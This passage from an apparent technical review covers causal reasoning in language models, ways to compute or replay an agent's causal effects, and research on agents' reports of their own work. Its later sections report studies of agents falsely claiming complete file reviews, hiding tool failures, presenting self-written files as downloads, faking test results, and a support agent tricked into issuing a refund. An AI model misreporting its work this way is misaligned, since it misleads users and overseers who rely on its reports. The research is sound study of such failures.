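In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,093 stories, each with a yes-or-no question about a cause. In one story, Janet is responsible for oiling a machine and forgets. Kate, who works in another department, notices and doesn't oil it either, and the machine breaks down. The question is whether Kate's failure to oil it caused the breakdown, and the expected answer is yes.

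The benchmark started from 133 stories that earlier researchers had tested on people. Zhang and colleagues made 30 more by asking about different events in them, and GPT-4o wrote another 930 by moving the stories to new settings. The team kept the original answer for each rewritten story instead of polling people again. They also labelled whether each event was an actual cause under Halpern's definition, whether it passed the but-for test, and whether it was intentional or broke a norm.

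Models from 2023 to early 2025 were tested first with the question alone and then with a procedure that made them identify the labelled factors and apply fixed rules to those factors.

| Model | Question alone | With factors and rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9% | 67.5% |
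| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |

On their own, the models did only slightly better than the 53.8% they would have scored by answering yes every time. But four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged just 65.75%. An individual often disagrees with the majority when opinion is nearly evenly split, and some of the rewritten stories may have changed what most people would say. So these older models matched the expected answers about as often as a typical person did.

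The gains in the last column are harder to interpret. When Zhang and colleagues applied their rules to the correct factors, they got the expected answer for every rewritten story. The procedure therefore gave the models rules that already fit the expected answers, and most of the remaining errors must come from misidentified events or factors. GPT-4 seemed to rely heavily on the but-for test and use Halpern's definition little, which would be a serious weakness in cases of preemption.

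DeepSeek-R1 and another model trained to reason at length before answering had the lowest scores without the procedure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflection doesn't help without a theory to guide it. Alternatively, these models may apply a stricter notion of cause than most people do.

Reasoning before answering did help in another task, in which people and models estimated how likely an effect was, given its possible causes. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that it raised the less human-like models' correlation with people's estimates to up to 0.85. But predicting an effect from known causes is a different skill from deciding afterwards which event was the cause.

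### When people and definitions disagree

A model can agree with people about what caused an event and still disagree with a formal definition of causation. In the experiment with the receptionist's pens, people tended to deny that the assistant caused the problem, although Halpern's 2015 definition counts both acts as causes because both were necessary. The rules used by Zhang and colleagues reproduce such judgments. If several events were all necessary, an event counts as the cause if it was intentional or broke a norm, and otherwise only if it bears the most responsibility. The benchmark's expected answer can therefore be "no" for an event that it also labels as an actual cause.

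In cases of preemption, people's judgments may match one definition of causation but not another. If people judge the deleted logs as they judged the balls, they will say that the agent's deletion crashed the audit, as Halpern's 2015 definition implies. A model that applies the but-for test and answers "No, the job would have deleted the logs anyway" would then lose a point on a benchmark scored by majority opinion, even though it described the server correctly.

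### Valid claims, invalid claims and pressure

The benchmark in Chang (2026), *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tests whether models can tell sound causal claims from unsound ones. It has 100 cases about correlations, 304 about interventions and 100 about counterfactuals. Chang gives the total as 454, but these numbers add up to 504. The newest of the five models tested was GPT-5.2, and the tests ended in January 2026.

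On the correlation cases, every model rejected at least 96% of the invalid claims, but some also rejected many valid ones. GPT-4-Turbo accepted all 50 valid claims and GPT-5.2 accepted 90%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 60% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 40%. A single accuracy score would hide this difference, because a model that rejects nearly every causal claim still does well on the invalid ones. An agent that did the same would tend to deny damage it had done.

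To measure the effect of pressure, Chang used the intervention cases. In one condition, the user argued for the wrong answer. In another, the user replied to the model's answer with a message such as "I suspect you are wrong, rethink", whether or not it was right. Chang's introduction blames social pressure for the models' reversals, but in the reported results the user's arguments had almost no effect on most models. The request to rethink had a much larger one:

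| Model | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected all of its wrong answers, but it had only about ten, and it also abandoned three quarters of its right ones. GPT-3.5 ended with the highest score because it had many errors to correct and kept most of its right answers. GPT-5.2 lost only about three points overall, so the large reversals in the older models may not be typical of newer ones. Still, GPT-5.2 abandoned one right answer in eight without any new evidence. A user who asks "Are you sure your change broke the build?" may therefore cause a model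 to retract a correct report.

On the counterfactual cases, GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while GPT-4-Turbo rejected 75%. Chang attributes this to excessive caution, because GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" in 92% of cases, meaning the answer depended on facts not given. However, Chang also counts only 15% of GPT-5.2's answers as excessive hedging and elsewhere describes its failure as accepting invalid claims, so it is unclear what went wrong. "Conditional" is also the right answer to some counterfactual questions, such as the earlier one about the two archive routes.

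Chang also found that a model's answer can contradict its reasoning. A model may correctly explain that something else caused both events, and then label the causal claim valid. To fix this, Chang used a second program that checks whether the answer follows from the reasoning, without seeing the answer key, and makes the model try again if it doesn't. GPT-5.2 gave fewer conditional answers with this procedure. But the procedure also includes instructions to be sceptical and ignore the user's hints, and Chang did not test which part caused the reduction.

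### Wording or structure

A model can sometimes answer a causal question correctly because the words in it often appeared together in the model's training data. On the CLadder benchmark, GPT-4 scored 62% and the first LLaMA model 44%. *Caliper* (2026) notes that GPT-4 may have been better at causal reasoning or simply have learned stronger associations between words such as "smoking" and "cancer". The scores can't distinguish these explanations, because every question combines a causal structure with familiar wording.

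Testing models on recent events can reduce the role of memory. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote questions based on news published after the models' training data ended. All four models, released by early 2024, scored lower on these questions than on older benchmarks. On the harder questions, Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% and LLaMA 2 7B got about half right. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalled causal knowledge from training. But the new questions may also have been harder than the older ones, since some included misleading causal claims. Zhang and colleagues also point out that language models generated all the answer labels.

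*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests language models with pairs of questions that have similar wording but opposite answers. In one pair, the answer to "Do more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon?" is no, and the answer to "Does the monsoon cause both more umbrella sales and more traffic jams?" is yes. The model is trained on one question from each pair and tested on the other, so copying the answer to the most similar training question would give the wrong answer.

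Researchers trained one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, in three ways: on answers alone, on reasoning steps followed by answers, and on reasoning steps that gradually stopped counting towards the training score. Each test had 1,000 questions.

| Causal structure | Before training | Answers alone | With reasoning steps | Steps gradually dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One event causes the other two | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
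| Each event causes the next | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% | 75.7% |
| Two events cause the third | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% | 84.9% |

After training on answers alone, the model scored about the same as before, so it seems to have learned little of any kind. Wang and colleagues take the poor results as a sign that the model relied on wording, but a model that always copied the answer from the paired question would have scored close to 0%.

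The reasoning steps helped because they taught the model to state the causal structure before answering. But when the researchers inserted the same irrelevant text before the reasoning steps in every training example, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the model trained on full reasoning steps and 9 points for the one whose steps were gradually dropped. The questions concern general causation, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can tell what caused a particular event, such as a traffic jam.

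### Causes where there are none

In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) survey research on how models identify causes in particular situations. They describe "causal hallucination", a tendency to infer causal links between unrelated events. The main evidence is a 2023 study of GPT models. One possible explanation is that training text contains many examples of causation and few of its absence, because writers often use phrases such as "led to" but seldom state that two events were unrelated.

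The problem can be worse in models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Qwen models often make the opposite mistake, answering that there isn't enough information when the text clearly supports a causal link. These results come from different tests and mostly older models, so we can't tell from them which error a current agent is more likely to make.

Zhao and colleagues list only four benchmarks for counterfactual reasoning and two for predicting the effect of an action, compared with more than twenty for finding or explaining causes in a text. Advanced models do very well on CRASS, one of the four, but its questions typically describe a single event and ask what would have happened without it. To assess the deleted logs, a model also has to consider the scheduled job. The survey similarly reports that models do well on tests of causes stated in short passages, but much worse when a long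 text describes several causes of different strengths.

### Judging their own effects

In all these tests, the model judges a story about someone else, and the story supplies most of the facts needed. Gerstenberg notes that written stories in psychology experiments often state what would have happened otherwise. An agent investigating the crash has to find the scheduled job itself, and may have no reason to look for it. In some newer benchmarks, the model identifies which step caused a recorded agent run to fail. This is closer to the agent's problem, but the judging model still did not act in that run.

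A language model may judge the cause of an outcome differently when it took the action itself. Psychologists have found that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on character. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a similar difference between language models in the role of actor and those in the role of observer.

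Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had models judge outcomes they had helped to produce. They paired 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, in a game that 764 people had also played. Each partner chose one of nine numbered locations, with higher numbers offering more food but a greater risk from a predator. The pair went to the midpoint between their choices and shared the result. Each agent then divided the credit for a success, or the blame for a capture, between itself and its partner.

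On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents claimed an average of 0.031 more credit for successes than blame for failures, compared with 0.081 for people. Two partners' true shares of responsibility should add up to 1 whether they succeed or fail, so the average difference would have been zero if every agent had judged accurately. The agents were therefore biased in their own favour, though less than people were.

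Agents also took more responsibility when they had chosen a riskier location than their partner. This effect was stronger after a capture in people and after a success in agents. A cautious agent can reasonably claim less blame for a capture, since its choice moved the pair away from danger. However, Okada and colleagues did not calculate how much each choice changed the chance of capture, so their results show a bias across the group but not whether any one agent judged its effect correctly.

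## Checking a causal claim by computation and by rerunning the agent

If we have a causal model of the server, a program can check an agent's claim "My deletion crashed the audit" by applying Halpern's definition of causation to the model. Usually we have only the recorded run, so we have to change a step, run the agent again and compare the results.

### Why actual causation is hard to compute

In the log example, we found by hand that holding J at its actual value shows that the deletion was a cause. In a larger model, we can hold any combination of the other variables, so with 35 of them there are 2³⁵ combinations, or about 34 billion. Once someone suggests the right combination, we can confirm it by solving the equations once. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly belong to the class NP. For the hardest of them, called NP-complete, every known method can take exponentially long.

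The minimality condition is hard to check for a different reason. To show that a set of events contains nothing unnecessary, we have to rule out every smaller subset under every choice of variables to hold fixed. A single counterexample refutes minimality, but there is no known shortcut for confirming it.

*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) proves that the 2005 version of the definition is harder still to check. Under that version, the outcome must hold under every subset of the imagined changes, so even confirming a suggested witness takes a search.

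| Version | Checking a single event | Checking a set of events |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete if every variable has two values, otherwise Σ₂ᴾ-complete | unnecessary, because causes are always single events |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Confirming a suggested answer to a problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ can require ruling out exponentially many possibilities. The D classes combine finding a witness with ruling out smaller causes, at the level of NP for D₁ᴾ and of Σ₂ᴾ for D₂ᴾ. Halpern's 2015 version is therefore easier to check than the one it replaced, though checking can still take exponential time in the worst case.

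### Handing the search to a solver

Many practical problems are much easier than the worst case. Satisfiability solvers, which are programs that look for values that make a formula of true-or-false variables true, often handle thousands of variables. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) expresses the 2015 definition as such a formula. The formula is true when the candidate cause changes, the outcome does not happen, and every other variable either follows its equation or keeps its actual value. The solver finds which variables to hold at their actual values.

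To test whether the deletion caused the crash, we need values that satisfy all of these conditions:

- C = 0 and D = 0
- J = not D, or J = 0
- M = (D or J), or M = 1
- C = M, or C = 1

Because C is 0, the last condition makes M equal 0. M must also follow its equation, so D and J must both be 0. Setting J to 0 breaks J's equation, but this is allowed because 0 is J's actual value. This is the same witness world as before, in which a working job leaves the directory alone. If we ask instead whether the job being switched on caused the crash, D has to stay at 1. M then cannot be 0, so the formula has no solution and the answer is no.

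Ibrahim and colleagues compared their solver-based method with an exhaustive search of every combination. On a security model with 36 variables, the exhaustive search often returned no answer within five minutes, while the solver took about a millisecond. On models with just over 4,000 variables, the basic version of their method took about 4 to 8 seconds, and a version that combined the search for a witness with the minimality check took less than 4 seconds.

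The basic version checks minimality by listing every solution, which can exhaust the computer's memory. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) instead uses a solver to find the solution that changes the fewest candidate events. Suppose the candidate cause is "the agent deleted the directory and renamed a temporary file". The solver only needs to change the deletion to save the audit, so it rejects the pair and returns the deletion alone.

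They tried this with two kinds of optimisation program on models of up to 8,207 variables. Both programs answered all 224 questions about the larger models. The faster one took at most about 70 seconds and the other at most about 100. The 2019 method answered 187 and ran out of memory or passed the two-hour limit on the rest.

A third program answers questions such as "Why did the audit crash?" without being given a candidate cause. It looks for a cause that requires changing or holding fixed as few variables as possible. This program answered 63 of 67 questions about large models. It took 63 seconds for the model with 8,207 variables but about 23 minutes for a more complex one with 6,600, and it ran out of memory at 7,150 variables.

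On our server, the third program would report that the audit crashed because the logs were missing. Changing M alone prevents the crash, whereas identifying the deletion as the cause requires changing D while holding J fixed. The report is true, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know who removed the logs. To find that out, we would next have to ask why the logs were missing.

These methods work only for models that have no loops and whose variables each have only two possible values. Most of the large test models were artificial or were versions of one security model scaled up by adding employees. The largest accident model, of a 2002 mid-air collision, has 95 variables, and the solvers handled it in under a second. For an agent's run, the bigger obstacle is getting correct equations, because a solver can't detect that a model leaves out the 03:00 job.

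### Redrawing a step of the run

When there is no such model, Shah uses the language model itself as the mechanism. Causal Agent Replay, released in June 2026, stores the exact state from which the agent made each decision. It can then intervene in five ways and let the agent continue from there.

| Intervention | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | nothing, but the agent decides again | it decides again at 02:00 what to do about the full disk |
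| Set the action | the agent's choice | it archives the logs |
| Replace the observation | a tool's result | the disk check reports plenty of space |
| Edit the context | the earlier messages | the instructions forbid deleting logs |
| Swap the policy | the language model from that step on | another model decides |

Shah repeats each intervention many times because the agent's choices are partly random and the results vary. A user-supplied scoring function rates each outcome from 0 to 1. The output is a distribution of outcomes with a confidence interval.

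To find the step responsible for a failure, the method keeps everything before a step as recorded, redraws the step, and lets the agent finish. Suppose our agent checks the disk, decides what to do, and later writes its report. When we redraw the decision, the agent archives the logs 60% of the time, in which case the audit runs. If we redraw it 20 times, we might see 8 crashes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 61% for the crash rate. The recorded run ended in a crash, so redrawing the decision clearly makes a difference.

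Redrawing the disk check produces about the same result, even if the check always returns the same reading, because the agent also makes its decision again. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, called the point of commitment. Here that step is the decision to delete, because redrawing the final report doesn't prevent any crashes.

This rule fails for an agent that makes the same mistake every time. If it chose to delete the logs in all 20 redraws, the audit would crash each time and the decision would seem to have no effect. Replacing deletion with archiving would reveal the effect, but someone has to think of archiving first. The point of commitment can also depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent had a 5% chance of restoring the logs from a backup at 03:30. This chance is hard to tell from zero with 20 reruns but clear with 1,000,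 which moves the point of commitment from the decision to delete the logs to the later failure to restore them.

Shah used an artificial model to test failures that happen only when two steps both go wrong. The stated total effect of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so it reduces the chance of failure by 0.91. Redrawing only the second reduces it by 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, well over the total effect of 0.91.

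Shah uses Shapley values to divide the total among the steps. For every combination of steps, or a sample of combinations when there are too many, the method holds those steps as recorded, redraws the others and measures how often the run fails. In this model, each of the two steps should receive 0.455. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for them and about 0 for an irrelevant third step, and the estimates added up to 0.909. In another artificial model, the point-of-commitment rule found the one step that mattered.

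These tests show that the calculations work when the answer is known and the model is tiny. Shah also demonstrates the method on a support agent tricked into issuing a refund, but doesn't measure how often the method finds the right step in real failures. A common alternative is to have a language model read the transcript. In the best such result Shah cites, from a 2025 benchmark, the model was correct about 14% of the time.

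### Looking for a replacement that rescues the run

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, published in May, search for a change that would have turned a failure into a success. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections. The method makes one correction, recomputes the later steps and checks the new result. The step's causal responsibility score is

CRS(sᵢ) = 1 if at least one of the three corrected runs succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

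If several corrections work, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words. Bonagiri and colleagues tested it on failed runs from four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 173 | 52.4% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 488 | 201 | 41.2% |
| SealQA Hard (questions requiring web search) | 146 | 32 | 21.9% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical questions requiring browsing) | 335 | 149 | 44.5% |
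| Total | 1,299 | 555 | 42.7% |

There are several reasons to be cautious about the total. The paper consistently reports running the corrected version only for MBPP. On the two browsing benchmarks, a language model judged whether the correction would have worked. When people reviewed 30 repairs from each, they confirmed 91% and 86% of the cases they could decide. The MBPP figures also contain an error, since the 523 successes and 488 failures add up to 1,011, not the stated 947 tasks.

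The model proposing the corrections also saw the right answer but was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the success rate of its proposals fell by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and 6 on MedBrowseComp, though it rose by 6 on MBPP. An agent investigating its own failure usually doesn't have the right answer. On GSM8K, the detailed log that the method requires lowered the agent's accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%.

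Bonagiri and colleagues report that 68% to 84% of the steps with a score of 1 were correctly identified. But a step gets a score of 1 if some correction rescues the run, and they use the same test to decide whether it was correctly identified. The figure should therefore be 100%, so it is unclear what the lower numbers measure. The numbers can't show that these steps caused the failures, because nobody knew the true causes.

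### Why a repair may not reveal the cause

Suppose that at 03:30, long after the deletion, our agent checks the server's temperature. Replacing this check with a command to restore the logs from a backup would save the audit, so the temperature check gets a score of 1. This is correct in the sense that checking the temperature *rather than restoring the logs* made a difference, but almost any step before 04:00 would get the same score. The score compares each action with whichever proposal turns out best, so it can't distinguish causing damage from failing to undo it.

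The score can also miss real causes. If all three proposals replace the deletion with doing nothing, or with compressing the logs in place, the 03:00 job still removes the directory and the deletion gets a score of 0. Two mistakes that would each have caused the failure can also both get 0, because correcting one still leaves the other to cause the failure.

Chance can produce false repairs too. Suppose an agent would succeed in 20% of fresh attempts from a certain step. Even if the three corrections do nothing useful, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the three reruns will succeed. We can detect this by redrawing the step without correcting it, as Shah does, and comparing the success rates with and without the correction. Bonagiri and colleagues report several variations of their experiment, but none includes this comparison.

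Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) restrict the replacements more tightly in *Tracing the Cascade*, which studies an agent that answers questions about proteins. A checking program looks for claims in the run that several independent sources contradict, replaces some of them with corrected versions, and lets the agent continue. If the final answer becomes correct, Feng and colleagues certify the replaced claims as the root cause. They repaired 65 of 141 failures (46.1%).

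This is better evidence of a cause because the method replaces only claims that appear to be false, so it would not identify our temperature check as the cause. But it keeps trying different or larger sets of corrections until one works, so the certified set may include errors that made no difference. To satisfy Halpern's minimality condition, it would also have to test the smaller sets. The remaining 76 failures also had causes, even though no correction fixed them.

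### What a rerun says about the original run

Suppose we replace the deletion with archiving and rerun the agent 20 times. Each rerun samples the agent's later choices again. Do the reruns show what would have happened that night, or only what tends to happen?

For the language model's own choices, *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* argues that there is no difference between the two. Let x be the prompt the model received, y its output, and x\* a different prompt. The probability that it would have written y\* is then

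P\*(y\* | y, x, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*).

To find out what a model might have written in response to a different prompt, we run it on that prompt. We can't learn more from the actual output, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the whole prompt and everything written so far. Changing the prompt therefore changes the conditions under which every token is written.

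This treats the model's choices as truly random, but in practice a computer makes them with pseudo-random numbers. If we knew those numbers and how the software used them, we could work out the exact output that another prompt would have produced. Users rarely have this information, and without it the output probabilities are consistent with many possible outputs, as in the example with the two archive routes. These details can arguably be ignored because the sampling software is only meant to imitate chance, so the particular numbers aren't part of the model.

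If we accept this, replaying an edited run is a sound way to study what the agent might have done next, and the answer will often be a probability. For example, if the audit runs in 12 of 20 reruns, there may be no fact at the edited step about whether this particular run would have succeeded.

When a step is redrawn from an unedited prompt, however, this account gives the actual output a probability of 1, so the agent would have done exactly what it did. Shah's redraws therefore measure how often an agent in that state makes the same choice, rather than describing an alternative version of that night. That frequency helps a developer who wants to prevent the next failure. But the claim that the deletion crashed the audit is about that night's deletion, and it could be true whether the agent would make the same choice in 5% of redraws or in all of them.

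The argument covers only the language model. As in the archive example, a faithful rerun must also restore outside conditions such as the state of the network. Shah acknowledges a related problem, that isolating the direct effect of one step would require the same random numbers in both versions of the run. That is difficult once the conversations have diverged.

### When the world cannot be put back

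Replaying a run also requires restoring everything the agent acted on. Suppose an engineer reruns our agent from 02:00 on the real server but makes it leave the log directory alone. The original run already deleted the directory, so the audit crashes again. The engineer may conclude that the deletion made no difference, but the rerun never tested a server that had the logs.

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services as limits on such comparisons. The text of a conversation can't recreate these, so a replay also needs a snapshot of the environment and the random seeds. Shah notes that a hosted language model may also give different answers to the same prompt, even with randomness switched off, because of rounding and how the provider groups requests. His tool therefore reports how often the replayed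 actions match the originals. In his tests, they matched exactly when the model ran alone on a local machine with a fixed seed.

Rerunning an agent with real tools can also do new damage. Twenty reruns of a refund agent could issue twenty refunds. Shah leaves real side effects out of scope and uses simulated tools, which avoids this damage but again requires a correct causal model. If the simulated server lacked the 03:00 job, the logs would survive in every rerun where the agent left them alone, and the replay would give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong answer.

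### Checking "My fix made the tests pass"

Code is one of the easier things to restore. Suppose an agent edited a function to fix a failing test and also upgraded a software package. It ran the test again, the test passed, and the agent reported, "My fix made the tests pass."

Before rerunning anything, we should check whether the agent also changed the test. If it did, we run the original test on the new code. If that test fails, the fix was not enough to pass the test the user cared about.

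Next, we run the original test 20 times on the original code with the old package, and 20 times on the code and package as they stood at 14:20. In the simplest case, the old version always fails and the new one always passes. If the old version now always passes, something outside the code has probably changed, such as a service that was down at 14:00. To tell whether the fix would have worked without the service's recovery, we then need the service's log and a way to simulate the outage.

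If the old version fails every time and the new one passes every time, two more sets of runs, one with only the fix and one with only the upgrade, separate the effects of the two changes.

| Upgrade without the fix | Fix without the upgrade | What made the test pass |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | the fix |
| fails | fails | the fix and the upgrade, because both were necessary |
| passes | fails | the upgrade |
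| passes | passes | either would have been enough |

The agent's report is accurate in the first row. In the second row, it should also mention the upgrade. In the third row, the report is false, even though the agent did edit the code and the test does pass.

Interpreting the bottom row also requires a record of which functions ran during the test, to show whether the fixed function still calls the package. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the fix and the upgrade are each part of a cause if both took effect. But if the fixed function no longer calls the package, the upgrade could not have helped at 14:20, just as the job had nothing to delete at 03:00, and the fix alone caused the pass.

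The original test may also be unreliable. Suppose the old version passes 6 times out of 20 and the new version passes every time. The fix and the upgrade together have clearly made the test more reliable, but it might have passed at 14:20 without them. If the true pass rates are 30% and 100%, there is a 70% probability that the test would have failed at 14:20 without the changes. With only 20 runs, the old version's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, so that probability could be as low as 48%.

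To check the claim in the agent's report, we have to keep the edit it made and run the test with and without it. None of these checks involves rerunning the agent. If we restored the code from 14:00 and let the agent try again, it might write a different fix each time, so we would only learn how often it finds one that works.

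## What agents report about their actions and effects

Most users never run checks like these and rely only on the agent's own message. Most research on whether such messages are true concerns act claims, such as "I read every file". Fewer studies test state claims, and hardly any test causal claims.

### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents on five long but feasible review tasks. The agents had to plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review a server configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. They were also asked to say how they had scoped the review. No tool was broken, and nobody pressured the agents. All the files for a task fitted into each model's context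 window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so no agent had to skip any.

The researchers then compared each final message with the record of the agent's tool calls. They counted a file as read if the agent, or any subagent it had given part of its work to, had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

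In an incomplete run, where the agent left some files unread, it could admit this, not mention it, or claim to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues call the run misleading in the last two cases. A language model classified the agents' messages, using the measured list of unread files. Eight of the twelve models ran in their developers' own coding tools, and the other four, which were open-weight, ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

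| Model | Runs with an unread file | Of these: admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed to have read everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

The models misled users in 59% (Claude Opus 5) to 96% (GPT-5.6-luna) of incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 would look like the most honest model by far if only explicit false claims were counted, but with silence included, it misled users about as often as Claude Fable 5. Silence matters here because the models had been asked about the scope of the review.

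Agents that had seen less than a tenth of the text claimed to have reviewed all of it about as often as agents that had seen nearly all of it.

False claims of a complete review can hide problems. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, such as faults an auditor ought to report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users at least knew the review was unfinished. That rate was higher partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find.

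The 67.9% figure does not apply to agents' work in general. The researchers chose large collections of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. They also refined the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Reports after a tool has failed

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how eleven models behave when they cannot do a task. The 200 tasks all involved reading or downloading a file, and each had an obstacle. In some, the tool for opening the file was broken. In others, the file lacked the necessary information, the agent had no download tool, or the document it had to download did not exist. In the rest, the agent could not open the right file but could open a decoy with a similar name.

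They define "upward deception" by comparing two judgments of success. Let g be the user's goal, R the agent's final report and τ its trajectory. Let Φ equal 1 if the task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it does not. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

so the report indicates success and the trajectory shows failure. As with overclaiming, the definition doesn't require that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

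When the file-reading tool was broken, Kimi-K2 gave an answer without reporting the failure in 97.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, at 27.5%. When a decoy file was present, GLM-4.5 answered from the wrong file without saying so in 90% of cases. Telling the agents not to behave this way reduced the problem only slightly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

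An answer that doesn't mention a broken tool is not always a false act claim. Some tasks required a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice answer, which leaves little room to report the problem. Guo and colleagues found that strict formats made the behaviour much more common. An agent that returns only "B" has concealed the tool failure, but the person who wrote the task shares the responsibility.

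The format is no excuse for agents that wrote a file themselves and presented it as the download. The state claim "The file is in your folder" is true, and a program that checks the folder will confirm it, but the agents misreported how the file got there. To catch this, a checker would have to look for a successful download in the tool log or compare the file's contents with the original.

### Damage the agent does not mention

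False claims about an agent's actions contradict its own record. An agent can also report its actions correctly but be wrong about their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but instead deleted the user's home directory, which that symbol also stands for on a command line. Another wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

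Some of the reports describe how the agent reacted to the damage. In 68% of these, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised. Zhong and colleagues say the agent lied in the remaining 11%, for example by faking test results or inventing steps for recovering the data.

These percentages come from complaints. People have little reason to post about an agent that noticed and fixed its mistake, so the collection probably overstates how often agents continue without correcting one. The evidence also doesn't establish that agents "lied", because a user who sees a false statement usually cannot tell whether the agent knew it was false.

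Agents often had no easy way to notice a command's side effects, because its output rarely lists every file it changed. A routine command to build a program may run a script from an outside package, which may read the user's passwords or change settings elsewhere on the machine. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes. Agents detected and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task.

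Agents also overlook visible evidence that an action failed. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) studied what agents do when an action changes nothing. In one case, an agent had to send two colleagues, Mike and Mark, separate messages about their passwords. It clicked to open the conversation with Mark, but the screen still showed the conversation with Mike. The agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

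To repeat such cases exactly, the researchers froze the run just before the decision and asked different models for the next step. When the environment had not changed as expected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted on a false assumption 21% of the time, GPT-4o 39%, and two Llama models 56%. These scores are approximate because the language model that graded the answers agreed with human labels in only 76% of a sample. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. The test measured the agents' next actions rather than their reports to users, but an agent that acts as if its click worked will probably report that it did.

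### Progress reports that lag behind the work

The errors so far mostly make the agent's work look better than it was. Progress reports often err the other way. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) used an existing test in which agents help simulated customers with telephone and internet problems. They required each message to the customer to end with one of four labels:

- The agent is still gathering information.
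- It is about to act and has changed nothing yet.
- It has changed something but the task is unfinished.
- The task is complete.

They found the correct label by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. If the agent had not yet acted, they accepted either of the first two labels, because the state doesn't show which one is correct.

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
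|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

The figures for GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6 Astra were calculated without penalizing a formatting error that would otherwise have made many or all of their correct answers count as wrong. Four other models usually left the label out.

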